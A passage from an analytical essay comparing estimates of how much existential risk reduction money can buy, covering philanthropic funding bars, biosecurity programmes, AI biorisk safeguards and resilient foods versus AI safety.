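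Spending under the new policy would have had to roughly double to use up the capital in 20 years. That implies spending of about 4% of capital a year, a rate the foundation could sustain indefinitely. Karnofsky was in effect holding money back because he expected good projects to multiply faster than capital over the next few years.

He couldn't give much public detail about where the bar was, because it consists of particular grants. A proposal passes if the grantmaker thinks it is at least as good value as the weakest grants in tier 4, and only people who know those grants can apply the test. Several readers asked him to publish the list. One, who helped to start new charities, said it was much easier to judge whether a global health project would find funding than whether a biosecurity project would. Some feared that people would apply the tiers to whole organisations instead of single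 grants. Others pointed out that staff had compiled the list quickly, so a grant could easily be one tier off.

Karnofsky agreed that the foundation would ideally use a quite different method, estimating each grant's value per dollar, perhaps as a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, and comparing it with the weakest grant it would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to follow over his more informal judgement. He thought doing it well would take far more time than anyone had yet put in.

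Two years after Cotra gave the figure of $20 billion per basis point, Open Philanthropy used a budget and a ranking to draw its funding line. This is a serious reason not to treat her figure as the foundation's bar, as some later lists do. Ranking grants also takes much less information than estimating their cost per basis point. Someone can be fairly confident that one grant is better than another with no idea whether the better one removes a basis point of risk for $10 million or $10 billion.

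Karnofsky's percentages describe the bar in early 2023. The foundation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and the markets, the number of good projects and the other donors have all changed too.

### Different bars for different money

Organisations doing similar work can face different bars. One forum writer estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures then stopped funding several kinds of work. The writer guessed that the organisations affected had access to only about a quarter of the available money, and that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in one grant round of another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A smaller donor willing to fund them could therefore get better value than Good Ventures without being better at picking projects.

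The Long-Term Future Fund, the small grantmaker from the 2021 discussion, conveys its bar mostly through examples. It has published anonymized descriptions of applications it narrowly rejected. One of its staff guessed that fund managers write out a calculation for 5% to 20% of grants. When the fund appealed for donations in late 2024, it argued that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work by researchers and people changing careers, and left readers to judge how much a person-year reduces the risk.

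New money should lower funders' bars. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to have much more to give as they became able to sell their shares. He thought this made it more attractive to bring new people and projects into the field. If enough new people and projects arrive, the bar may not fall, since Karnofsky predicted in 2023 that good projects would grow faster than the money.

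### A unit for comparing grants

Some people who advise donors do what Karnofsky found unhelpful. *my cost effectiveness unit*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, proposes one scale for every kind of donation, priced in January 2026 dollars. The author is probably Zach Stein-Perlman, who does prioritisation research for longtermist donors and has mentioned writing LessWrong posts about it. He gave some of the most optimistic answers in 2021.

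The scale sets the expected value of everything at 100 as things stand and at 0 if the Sun exploded now. A "1% future-improvement" raises that value from 100 to 101. A donation's cost-effectiveness is 1x if it achieves a 1% future-improvement per $5 billion, and 2x if it does twice as much per dollar. The author chose $5 billion because it put many decent opportunities between 1x and 20x, a convenient range.

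A reader suggested renaming the unit "20 basis points per billion", since 1% for $5 billion is 100 basis points divided by 5. The author thought that name would also be fine, but worried that "points" suggests an absolute change when the unit is more of a relative one. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 40% and a future with a takeover is worth nothing, so all the value comes from the other 60% of cases. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point raises that 60% to 61%, an improvement of 1 ÷ 60, or 1.67%. A 1% improvement therefore needs a cut of 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points. At $5 billion, that is 12 basis points per billion, so reading the unit as 20 overstates it by two thirds.

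On this conversion, opportunities between 1x and 20x remove 12 to 240 basis points of risk per billion dollars, at roughly $83 million to $4 million per basis point. Some may remove less, because the scale also counts anything that would make a surviving civilisation better. Eliminating the takeover risk entirely would add about 67%. Making everyone perfectly wise, careful and cooperative would add 900%, though the author calls this estimate unstable.

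The post works through several examples. In the table, the unit itself equals a future-improvement of 0.0002% per $1 million.

| Spending | Main assumptions | Future-improvement per $1 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | $200 trillion per world saved | 0.0000005% | 0.0025x |
| Linch's 2021 prices | $100–300 million per bp, total risk of 45% | 0.00006–0.00018% | 0.3–0.9x |
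| AI safety nonprofits, next $10 million | 1% more funding adds 0.1% to the field's value | 0.0002% | 1x |
| A $50 million AI safety super PAC | 0.1% of the value of a US government that handles AI safety very well, itself worth 30 points of takeover risk | 0.001% | 5x |
| Alex Bores's campaign for the US House | A win is worth 0.25%, and $1 million raises his chances by 6 percentage points | 0.015% | 75x |

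The author warns that some of these inputs are real beliefs and others are placeholders. The nonprofit example shows how much one input can matter. It assumes the whole field costs $1 billion a year, lowers takeover risk by 0.8 percentage points and improves the future by another 0.6% in worlds without a takeover. Together these amount to about a 2% future-improvement, so the average dollar scores 10x. The next dollar scores only 1x, because the author assumes extra money goes to weaker people and projects. In a separate comment, Stein-Perlman valued a year of the same nonprofits at about 50 billion marginal dollars. If they spend $1 billion, the average dollar does 50 times as much good as the next one, not ten times.

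The Bores figure is high partly because it concerns money from small political donors. The author treats this money as much more valuable than charitable money from large donors and applies a separate bar to each. US law limits how much each person can give a candidate, so a campaign can't absorb a foundation's billions. The 75x score can therefore help an individual donor, but it gives little guidance about what a billion dollars could achieve.

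The most important inputs are the author's private judgements about how much various achievements would improve the future. They are also the hardest to check, because the author says they can't be published. One reader accepted this but mentioned an experiment in which Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare pieces of research in pairs. Their preferences were inconsistent and they disagreed widely. The same reader had anchored on Linch's old price of $100 million per basis point, and found it "kind of wild" that many opportunities could score between 1x and 20x. Linch had warned about that sort of anchoring.

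### Where the factor of 400 comes from

An opportunity that scores 1x is 400 times as good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar, and one that scores 20x is 8,000 times as good. Ordinary error in the inputs would not produce gaps that large. The author's rule for combining errors applies to an estimate that is the product of n independent, log-normally distributed inputs. If each input has a 50% chance of lying within a factor of q of its median, the product has a 50% chance of lying within a factor of q^√n of its own median. With four inputs and q = 1.3, that factor is 1.7 for one estimate and 1.7^√2, or 2.1, for the ratio of two such estimates.

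But 1.3 is very precise for a guess about existential risk. With q = 10, the same rule gives a factor of 100 for each estimate and about 670 for the comparison, which is more than the 400-fold gap between 0.0025x and 1x. Somebody who thinks the inputs are that uncertain can't learn much from that gap.

The two figures would differ even with perfect inputs, because they describe different things. Part of the gap can be roughly estimated from the post's illustrative numbers, which put the risk of an AI takeover at 40% and existential risk from pandemics at 2%. If a billion dollars removed the same share of either risk, it would reduce AI risk by 20 times as many basis points as pandemic risk. This fits with Cotra's view that AI work was more cost-effective, although she held that view when she thought transformative AI could be 30 to 40 years away, and many people have since come to expect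 it sooner.

The definition of the unit accounts for another factor of 1.6. On the author's scale, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point counts as 1.67%, while cutting the pandemic risk by one point counts as only 1.02% (1 ÷ 98), because people who survive the pandemic still face AI. Combined with the factor of 20 for the size of the risks, this explains a factor of about 33 and leaves a factor of 12 unexplained.

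The remaining factor of 12 could easily come from a difference in which marginal dollar is being estimated. Cotra was describing money spent after the better projects had run out, and the unit's author was considering the next grant in 2026. The unit's author thinks average spending is generally 1.5 to 50 times as effective as marginal spending. That range is for a different comparison, but it suggests that a twelvefold decline between the next dollar and the last one would be unremarkable. Cotra's deliberate caution must also account for part of the 12, though nobody has said how much.

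One adjustment would instead raise the unexplained factor, from 12 to about 50. The author considers the possibility that a dollar in late 2021 was worth four times as much to this kind of work as a dollar at the start of 2026. If so, Linch's price of $100 million falls from 0.9x to about 0.2x, and the last-dollar figure falls to about 0.0006x.

The division is unproven because it relies on placeholder inputs, above all the assumption that a dollar removes the same share of both risks, which is the input people know least about. It does show that Cotra and the unit's creator could agree about every project and still publish numbers 400 times apart. A donor choosing between AI grants in 2026 can ignore the floor, because every serious proposal will pass it. The floor is more useful to someone deciding whether tens of billions of dollars could still do any good after the best projects are funded.

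## Biosecurity: what a $250 billion programme was assumed to buy

Cotra's last-dollar figure came from a pathogen-response programme that one foundation could afford. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost of a far larger programme to provide better human and animal health systems in every country for a century. They were responding to the view that disease is too unlikely to wipe out humanity to be worth spending money to prevent.

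They accepted many of the reasons to doubt that a disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every treatment. Evolution also tends to make the deadliest strains worse at spreading. But biotechnology might remove that last protection, and even a tiny risk of extinction could justify a lot of spending if humanity's whole future is at stake.

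### Three ways to guess the risk

No biological attack has come close to causing extinction, so the risk can't be extrapolated directly from past attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three indirect methods to estimate it and warned that each gives only a rough order of magnitude.

The first uses an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 from an engineered pandemic at 2%, and from a natural one at 0.05%. These are estimates of exactly the right quantity, but nobody had checked whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities, or corrected for who chose to reply.

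The second model concerns research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that accidents in such research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the US, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a number they admitted was "somewhat arbitrary". That makes the yearly existential risk between 16 and 800 in a billion.

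The third model uses the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor, which is about three for chemical and biological terrorism. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^(−0.5), so about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion. If there is one attack a year, and one in ten attacks that large leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million.

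For war, the power law's exponent is −0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons caused the deaths, and a 10% chance that extinction followed. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives an extinction risk of 5 in 10 million a year. The power law extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people to ones that would kill most of humanity, and it doesn't account for any of the obstacles the sceptic listed.

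It also has no term for improvements in biotechnology, which is why the authors called their models conservative. Snyder-Beattie later led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he put the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1% to 3% "in our lifetimes". That is close to the survey's estimate and about a hundred times the highest figure from the other two models.

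### $250 billion for 1% of the risk

The World Bank had estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring every country's health systems up to minimal international standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that doing this for a century would cost about $250 billion, or $2.5 billion a year on average.

They had no such source for the effect on extinction risk. The US government alone was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but they knew of no study that measured how much this reduced the chance of even an ordinary pandemic. They therefore assumed that the programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk. They chose a figure well below the World Bank's 20% because anyone who built a pathogen that could cause extinction would probably design it to get past medical defences.

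A 1% relative reduction in the survey's 2% risk is 0.02 percentage points, or 2 bp. Dividing that by $250 billion gives 0.008 bp per billion dollars.

| Source of the risk estimate | Risk per century | Cost per life-year | bp per billion | Price of one bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 2% | $0.125 | 0.008 | $125 billion |
| Survey, natural pandemic | 0.05% | $5 | 0.0002 | $5 trillion |
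| Pathogen research, high | 0.008% | $31 | 0.000032 | $31 trillion |
| Pathogen research, low | 0.00016% | $1,600 | 0.00000064 | $1,600 trillion |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% | $18 | 0.000056 | $18 trillion |
| Power law, war | 0.005% | $50 | 0.00002 | $50 trillion |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie published the costs per life-year, and the last two columns convert them. The same programme can cost 12.5 cents per life-year and $125 billion per basis point because the future they assumed is so large. They took a population of ten billion lasting another 1.6 million years, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, and rounded this down to 10¹⁶. One basis point of that is a trillion life-years, so the cost per life-year is the cost per basis point divided by a trillion. If humanity's future were a hundredth as long, each life-year would cost a hundred times as much, but the cost per basis point would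 stay the same.

The authors also discounted future lives, for policymakers who mainly care about people alive now or soon. With a 5% discount rate, the survey's estimates give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, still within the $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable for healthcare. The pathogen-research model gives $330,000 to $16 million and the power law $190,000 to $500,000, so on those models ordinary healthcare is better value. The authors estimate that the extinction risk has to exceed about one in 10,000 a year for the programme to be cost-effective on near-term grounds alone.

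### The input nobody modelled

The survey's estimate for engineered pandemics and the low estimate for pathogen research differ by a factor of 12,500 in bp per billion, entirely because they use different estimates of the risk. Every row assumes the same 1% reduction in risk, so the table doesn't show how uncertain that figure is.

The assumed 1% reduction in risk and the $250 billion cost together limit how cost-effective the programme can appear. Even if a biological catastrophe were certain to end humanity this century, removing 1% of that risk would be a reduction of 100 basis points, or 0.4 basis points per billion dollars. Each basis point would cost $2.5 billion, so no estimate of the risk could bring the cost down to the $100 million to $1 billion that Linch was prepared to consider.

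The 1% also fits engineered pandemics better than natural ones, because its justification is that someone designing a pathogen would plan around medicine. If the World Bank's 20% applied to the survey's natural risk, the programme would remove 1 bp, or 0.004 bp per billion. That is twenty times the figure in the table and half the figure for engineered pandemics, even though the engineered risk is 40 times as high in the survey. However, the World Bank wasn't estimating the effect of better clinics on natural pandemics bad enough to kill everyone, so the 20% may not apply to them.

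The 1% guess hardly needed to be accurate for the paper's purpose, which was to compare preventing extinction with preventing smaller attacks. The same programme would prevent smaller attacks at a cost of $250,000 or more per life-year, and preventing extinction was at least 100 times as cost-effective even on the most pessimistic model. The paper correctly notes that a cheaper programme would improve both sides equally and leave the comparison unchanged. A price per basis point is much more sensitive to the guess, because any error in the 1% changes it by the same factor.

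### Why philanthropists' figures are higher

At best, the programme reduces risk by 0.008 basis points per billion dollars, about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's deliberately cautious lower bound. Linch's figure of $100 million per basis point implies 1,250 times as much risk reduction per dollar as the programme achieves. The two estimates need not conflict, because the programme's figure is an average over $250 billion of public spending, while a philanthropist is estimating the effect of the next grant.

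Some of the spending could reduce risk far more per dollar than the average. In an extreme case, the first $2 billion could go to the few laboratories and warning systems that matter most and remove both basis points, while the other $248 billion removed nothing. A donor who funded only that first part would get 1 bp per billion, though the average over the whole programme would still be 0.008. Even 1 bp per billion costs more per basis point than Linch's lower price, so averaging can't be the only reason for the gap.

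Most of the $250 billion buys general healthcare. A government might want better clinics because they would prevent a great deal of ordinary disease, but the calculation counts the full amount as the cost of reducing extinction risk. A foundation that cares mainly about extinction can instead look for projects aimed at the worst cases. The paper suggests some, including contingency plans for extreme pandemics and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. At the time, three people supported the treaty for less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

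A biological weapons body of that size would cost $7.7 billion over a century. To match the health programme's 0.008 bp per billion, it would have to remove only 0.06 bp, or about 0.03% of a 2% risk. That is a small reduction to expect from an organisation meant to stop states from building the weapons, although a larger staff would not guarantee it.

### Detection, shelters, masks and clean air

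In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, published in January 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley listed narrower measures and thought most of them could each cut catastrophic biological risk by "more than 1% or so". They gave the example that if the risk over the next century is 1%, each project removes at least one basis point. These projects cost far less than the $250 billion that Snyder-Beattie had assumed, five years earlier, would remove 1% of the risk.

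One of the projects was an early-detection centre, where a small team would sequence all the genetic material in samples from volunteer travellers to detect pathogens nobody had thought to test for. The authors believed the right team could do this for less than $50 million a year, or up to $5 billion over a century. If the centre reduced a 2% risk by 1% of its value, that would be 0.4 bp per billion. This is 50 times the figure for health systems, entirely because the cost is lower. The 1% is no better supported than before, since the authors said they had not investigated the particulars thoroughly and didn't attach the figure to this project specifically. They also suspected that good executives might be scarcer than money, in which case an estimate per dollar omits the main constraint.

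Shelters are the only narrow measure with its own estimates of cost and effect. Snyder-Beattie roughly estimated that a specially designed bunker would cost $100 million to $300 million, though he said he had no expertise in logistics. In a later forum exchange, a participant who had looked at the cost of comparable projects put the total at $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. Another participant assumed that the bunker would halve the risk of biological extinction from 2031 to 2050. He used a superforecaster estimate to set that risk at 0.00269%, or 0.27 basis points (bp), and calculated a reduction of 0.34 bp per billion dollars, or about $3 billion per basis point.

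His calculation used a cost of $398 million, near the bottom of the range, because he averaged the number of bunkers a dollar might buy, and the low-cost possibilities dominate that average. A funder committed to finishing one bunker whatever it costs should use the expected cost instead, which is about $10 billion on the same distribution and lowers the result to 0.013 bp per billion. The risk estimate matters even more. If the survey's 2% is right and spread evenly over the century, the 20 years contain 40 bp of risk. The $398 million bunker would remove 20 of them, or 50 bp per billion, which is 150 times his result even with the same assumptions about the bunker itself.

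Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that 30 million reusable respirators, enough for people who would have to go outside during a catastrophe, would cost $150 million to $300 million. The respirators last 20 years in storage. Assuming the same 40 bp of risk over those years, a $300 million stockpile would have to remove 0.75% of the risk to achieve 1 bp per billion dollars, and 7.5% to achieve 10 bp. These shares don't seem absurd for equipment that could keep power stations and waterworks running, but they are thresholds rather than estimates of the stockpile's effect. Shipping and logistics would also add to the cost.

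Germicidal ultraviolet light kills pathogens in indoor air, and a wavelength called far-UVC is probably safe for people to be around. Researchers at two nonprofits, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, estimated that the best use of ultraviolet light, filters and ventilation in all US public buildings would cost $120 billion to $420 billion. They expected it to cut the spread of respiratory disease across the population by 30% to 75%, with a median of 52.5%. One commenter on Founders Pledge's *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* guessed that public buildings, on one definition, account for less than 10% of US transmission. If so, even perfectly clean air in them could not cut the total by 30%.

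How much a cut in transmission reduces extinction risk also depends on the pathogen. If each infected person would normally infect two others, a 52.5% cut brings the number to 0.95 and the outbreak dies out. If each would normally infect four, the cut leaves 1.9 and the disease keeps spreading, though more slowly, which might or might not allow enough time to develop a vaccine. The two nonprofits' case was largely about ordinary pandemics. They valued a 1% cut in the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID at $100 billion, so a programme that removed a few per cent of that risk would pay for itself even without counting any reduction in extinction risk.

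### Safeguards against AI-enabled attacks

The effect of a safeguard is easier to find in a study of AI. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants answered first without conditions and then assuming that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, had reached various levels of ability.

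The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

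The experts also estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most capable models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

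These are opinions about a hypothetical world, and they can change. Most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 estimates after seeing the results of a mid-2025 laboratory trial of AI assistance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Still, the stated fall from 1.25% to 0.4% came from dozens of people, and the estimates for clinics and masks have less support than that.

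It isn't yet a fall in existential risk. The 0.85 points are 85 bp of epidemic risk a year, and almost no epidemic with 100,000 deaths would threaten humanity's survival. To finish the calculation, someone would need the chance q that such an epidemic turns into an existential catastrophe and the yearly cost c of the safeguards in billions of dollars:

bp per billion = 85 × q ÷ c

If q is one in 10,000, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for global pandemics, the safeguards remove 0.0085 bp a year and can cost at most $8.5 million a year to achieve 1 bp per billion dollars. If q is one in 100, they can cost up to $850 million a year. The cost should include the companies' security work, the screening and its enforcement, and any research lost when models refuse legitimate questions.

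Ordinary damages give an idea of what the safeguards are worth, as opposed to what they cost. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, and estimates the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. At that rate, removing 0.85 percentage points of yearly risk would be worth around $200 billion a year, so a government could justify quite expensive safeguards even if q were zero.

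A donor would spend less, because companies and governments would pay for the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a $10 million campaign raises the chance of ten years of safeguards by ten percentage points, which amounts to one expected year. If the dangerous AI capability exists throughout those ten years, the campaign achieves 0.85 bp per billion dollars when q is one in 10,000 and 85 bp when q is one in 100. The donor would need to know what the campaign costs, how much it changes the odds of a law and how often a large epidemic becomes an existential one, and none of these can be worked out from the study's 85 bp.

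## Nuclear work: resilient foods compared with AI safety

Nuclear estimates also depend on how likely a large disaster is to become an existential one. Even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave most of humanity alive on the day it ended, and much of the existential danger would come later. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for five to ten years and ruin harvests around the world, which researchers call nuclear winter. The risk therefore has two factors:

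existential risk from nuclear war = chance of war × chance that the war permanently ruins humanity's future

Arms control, diplomacy and safer warning systems reduce the first factor, and plans for feeding people without normal harvests reduce the second. Halving either factor halves the risk. Preventing a war also saves the people in the target cities, whom a food programme can't help. A food programme would also help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. If diplomacy halves the chance of war, the same food programme removes only half as much nuclear risk.

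### How the resilient foods model works

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) agree that preventing nuclear war would be best, but point out that governments already spend billions of dollars a year on prevention, while hardly anyone prepares for the famine that could follow. The world stores about half a year's food, and by one estimate they cite, about 90% of those who survived the war would die if the sun were blocked for five years. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and building up those stores quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

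Resilient foods need little or no sunlight. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The proposed funding would pay for research, pilot plants and planning, so that countries could scale up production after a catastrophe.

They measure the benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential. A war could reduce that potential by causing extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, or by leaving survivors with worse values that later shape powerful AI. This measure is somewhat broader than existential risk, so converting it into bp probably gives figures that are a little too high.

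The model multiplies the yearly chance of a catastrophe by the potential it would destroy, the share of that loss the programme would prevent, and the number of years the preparations stay useful. It includes full-scale war between the US and Russia and smaller shocks that cut world harvests by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents. One version uses a survey of researchers for the losses and the programme's effect, and co-author Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The table gives the average inputs.

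| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% harvest shock | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost in such a shock | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | about $100 million | $40 million |

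With Sandberg's inputs, preparing for full-scale war saves 0.5% × 7% × 20% = 0.007% of humanity's potential a year, or 0.7 bp. Over 75 years, that is about 53 bp for $40 million, or roughly 1,300 bp per billion dollars. The survey inputs give 385 bp for $100 million, or 3,850 bp per billion. Both results are far higher than the most optimistic answer to the 2021 forum question, which was 40 bp per billion.

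In the survey version, 234 of the 385 bp come from the 10% harvest shocks, so most of the benefit depends on the respondents' view that a sudden 10% fall in food production would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg's estimate of the damage from the same fall is about 400 times smaller, and almost all the benefit in his version comes from full-scale war scenarios.

The model also includes a small deduction for moral hazard, the possibility that a backup food supply would make governments less afraid of nuclear war. The authors base this on the Cold War, when the prospect of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold and arsenals shrank by about 20%. They think the smaller arsenals reduced the potential damage by around 10%. A 10% response to a 1,000% increase suggests a deduction of about 1%. For full-scale war, the survey version deducts 4% and Sandberg's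 version deducts 0.4%.

### The AI side of the comparison

The AI safety estimate comes from an adapted version of an unpublished model that starts from an average existential risk of about 5%. The model assumes that around 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, so each added researcher averts 0.006% of the risk on average. The first added researcher averts 1.4 times as much because returns diminish, and each person who joins now eventually leads to a total of 2.3 researchers. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.1 bp per career, or 17 bp per billion dollars if a career costs $6 million.

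The paper reports ranges instead of these products of averages. A gain of 10⁻¹³ of humanity's potential per dollar equals 1 bp per billion dollars, so the ranges convert as follows.

| Spending | bp per billion (5th to 95th percentile) | Price of one bp |
|---|---|---|
| Food programme, survey version | 20 to 20,000 | $50 million to $50,000 |
| Food programme, Sandberg's version | 300 to 8,000 | $3.3 million to $125,000 |
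| AI safety, after the first $3 billion | 0.2 to 100 | $5 billion to $10 million |

With average inputs, resilient foods are about 75 times as cost-effective as AI safety in Sandberg's version, but the paper gives a ratio of only 10. The difference probably comes from how the paper calculates its averages. It draws the number of AI researchers from a bell curve whose lower tail reaches zero, and when a draw is close to zero, adding one researcher appears extremely valuable. A few such draws could raise the average for AI safety above the 95th percentile of its estimates. The authors accept that the ratios are fragile and put more weight on how often resilient foods are more cost-effective.

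### Diminishing returns and the stated confidence

The authors assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total spending achieves the same amount. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to one divided by the money already spent. Less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods as a response to catastrophe, so the next dollar should do about 100 times as much as the 100-millionth. In the survey version, this makes the next dollar about 20 times as effective as the average one. (The paper's text says 5 times, but its own table and the logarithmic rule both give about 20.)

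| Dollar spent on food | Survey version: ratio to AI safety | Confidence that food wins | Sandberg's version: ratio to AI safety | Confidence that food wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average of the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The confidence is the share of the model's random draws in which resilient foods do better than AI safety. It takes the model's structure and input ranges as given. Denkenberger and colleagues write that uncertainty about theory and structure is very large and significantly reduces their overall confidence. The short summary of their paper on the website of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches these foods, omits that warning. It gives "a confidence of at least 84%" and recommends resilient foods as a top priority.

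The table compares the first $100 million for resilient foods with money for AI safety beyond the first $3 billion. A neglected field can win that comparison even if it matters much less overall. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, says that AI safety is more important and should get more money in total.

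The AI safety field has also grown. The 2022 paper put annual spending on it at about $10 million, while the cost-effectiveness unit of January 2026 assumes $1 billion. If ten times as many people now work on safety as the paper projected, logarithmic returns reduce the AI figure from 17 to 1.7 bp per billion. But the 2026 unit also assumes a 40% chance of an AI takeover, more than seven times the paper's AI risk. Using that higher risk raises the figure to about 13.

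Earlier AI would do more to weaken the case for resilient foods. The authors expect food preparations to lose their value once AI can do everything people can, because it will either have destroyed humanity or made feeding everyone much easier. If that happens in ten years, Sandberg's estimate falls from 1,300 bp per billion dollars to about 175, because the benefit lasts ten years instead of 75. The survey version falls by half.

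### Who supplied the inputs

ALLFED ran the survey. It wrote to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four of the eight were ALLFED affiliates, and two were authors of the paper. ALLFED asked how much a war would reduce humanity's potential "if there had been no ALLFED", and how much of the loss the organisation had already prevented.

The authors expect answers from ALLFED members to overstate both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of the foods, and they say the survey's wording biased answers in the same direction. In their defence, they say that a survey includes more points of view than their own guesses would, and that two of the four authors have also published on AI safety. The person credited with the survey's figure, apparently Denkenberger, says in a forum comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* that his own estimate of the loss from nuclear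 war is lower.

Sandberg's version is a partial check, because it also favours food even though he expects a war to do only a sixth as much damage as in the other version. But he is also an author. His range for that damage is only 5% to 10%, which partly explains why his version gives the more confident result.

The paper also describes its estimates of the chance of war as low, because they leave out wars involving China and the survey version counts only wars that begin by mistake. Resilient foods don't have to beat AI safety to deserve funding. The paper cites an earlier estimate that preparing for 10% harvest shocks would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each, and that case for funding doesn't depend on any view about the far future.

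### The damage after a war

To test their result, the authors set several inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. The next dollar for AI safety beat the next dollar for food only after they had changed three inputs in the survey version or five in Sandberg's. They therefore call the result robust, but the test can't detect a range that is too narrow. On Sandberg's inputs, even the pessimistic end assumes that a full-scale war destroys 5% of humanity's potential.

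Nearly all the benefit in his version comes from preparing for such a war, so the value of resilient foods falls roughly in proportion to the loss the war would cause. The 100-millionth dollar is four times as good as AI safety under his original estimate, but would be worse if the loss were below 1.75%. The next dollar is 100 times as good, and would be worse if the loss were below 0.07%.

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% this century, or 0.001% a year. Dividing that by Sandberg's 0.5% yearly chance of war suggests that a nuclear war would destroy about 0.2% of humanity's potential on average. The next dollar spent on resilient foods would then still do about three times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, but the 100-millionth would do only about a ninth as much. A donor who uses this damage estimate and accepts the rest of the model should fund only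 the first few million dollars of food research.

### Grilo's one in a million

Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, reaches a much lower number, for extinction only. He had some reason to want a higher one, since he was working as a contractor for ALLFED, as a draft of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* discloses. His estimate has three factors:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or about one in 1.8 billion

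The first is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war. Grilo derived it from a forecast on the site Metaculus, which put the chance of a detonation before 2050 at 29%. The yearly chance is close to the historical rate, as nuclear weapons were used in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023.

The second is the chance that a detonation leads to a war so large that the world can't produce enough food. Grilo simulated the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and the soot each would produce. He assumed that people would share food equally, eat what is now animal feed and waste nothing at home. Under those assumptions, it would take about 84 million tonnes of soot to cause a global shortage. The two estimates he used for soot per kiloton differ by a factor of nearly 70.

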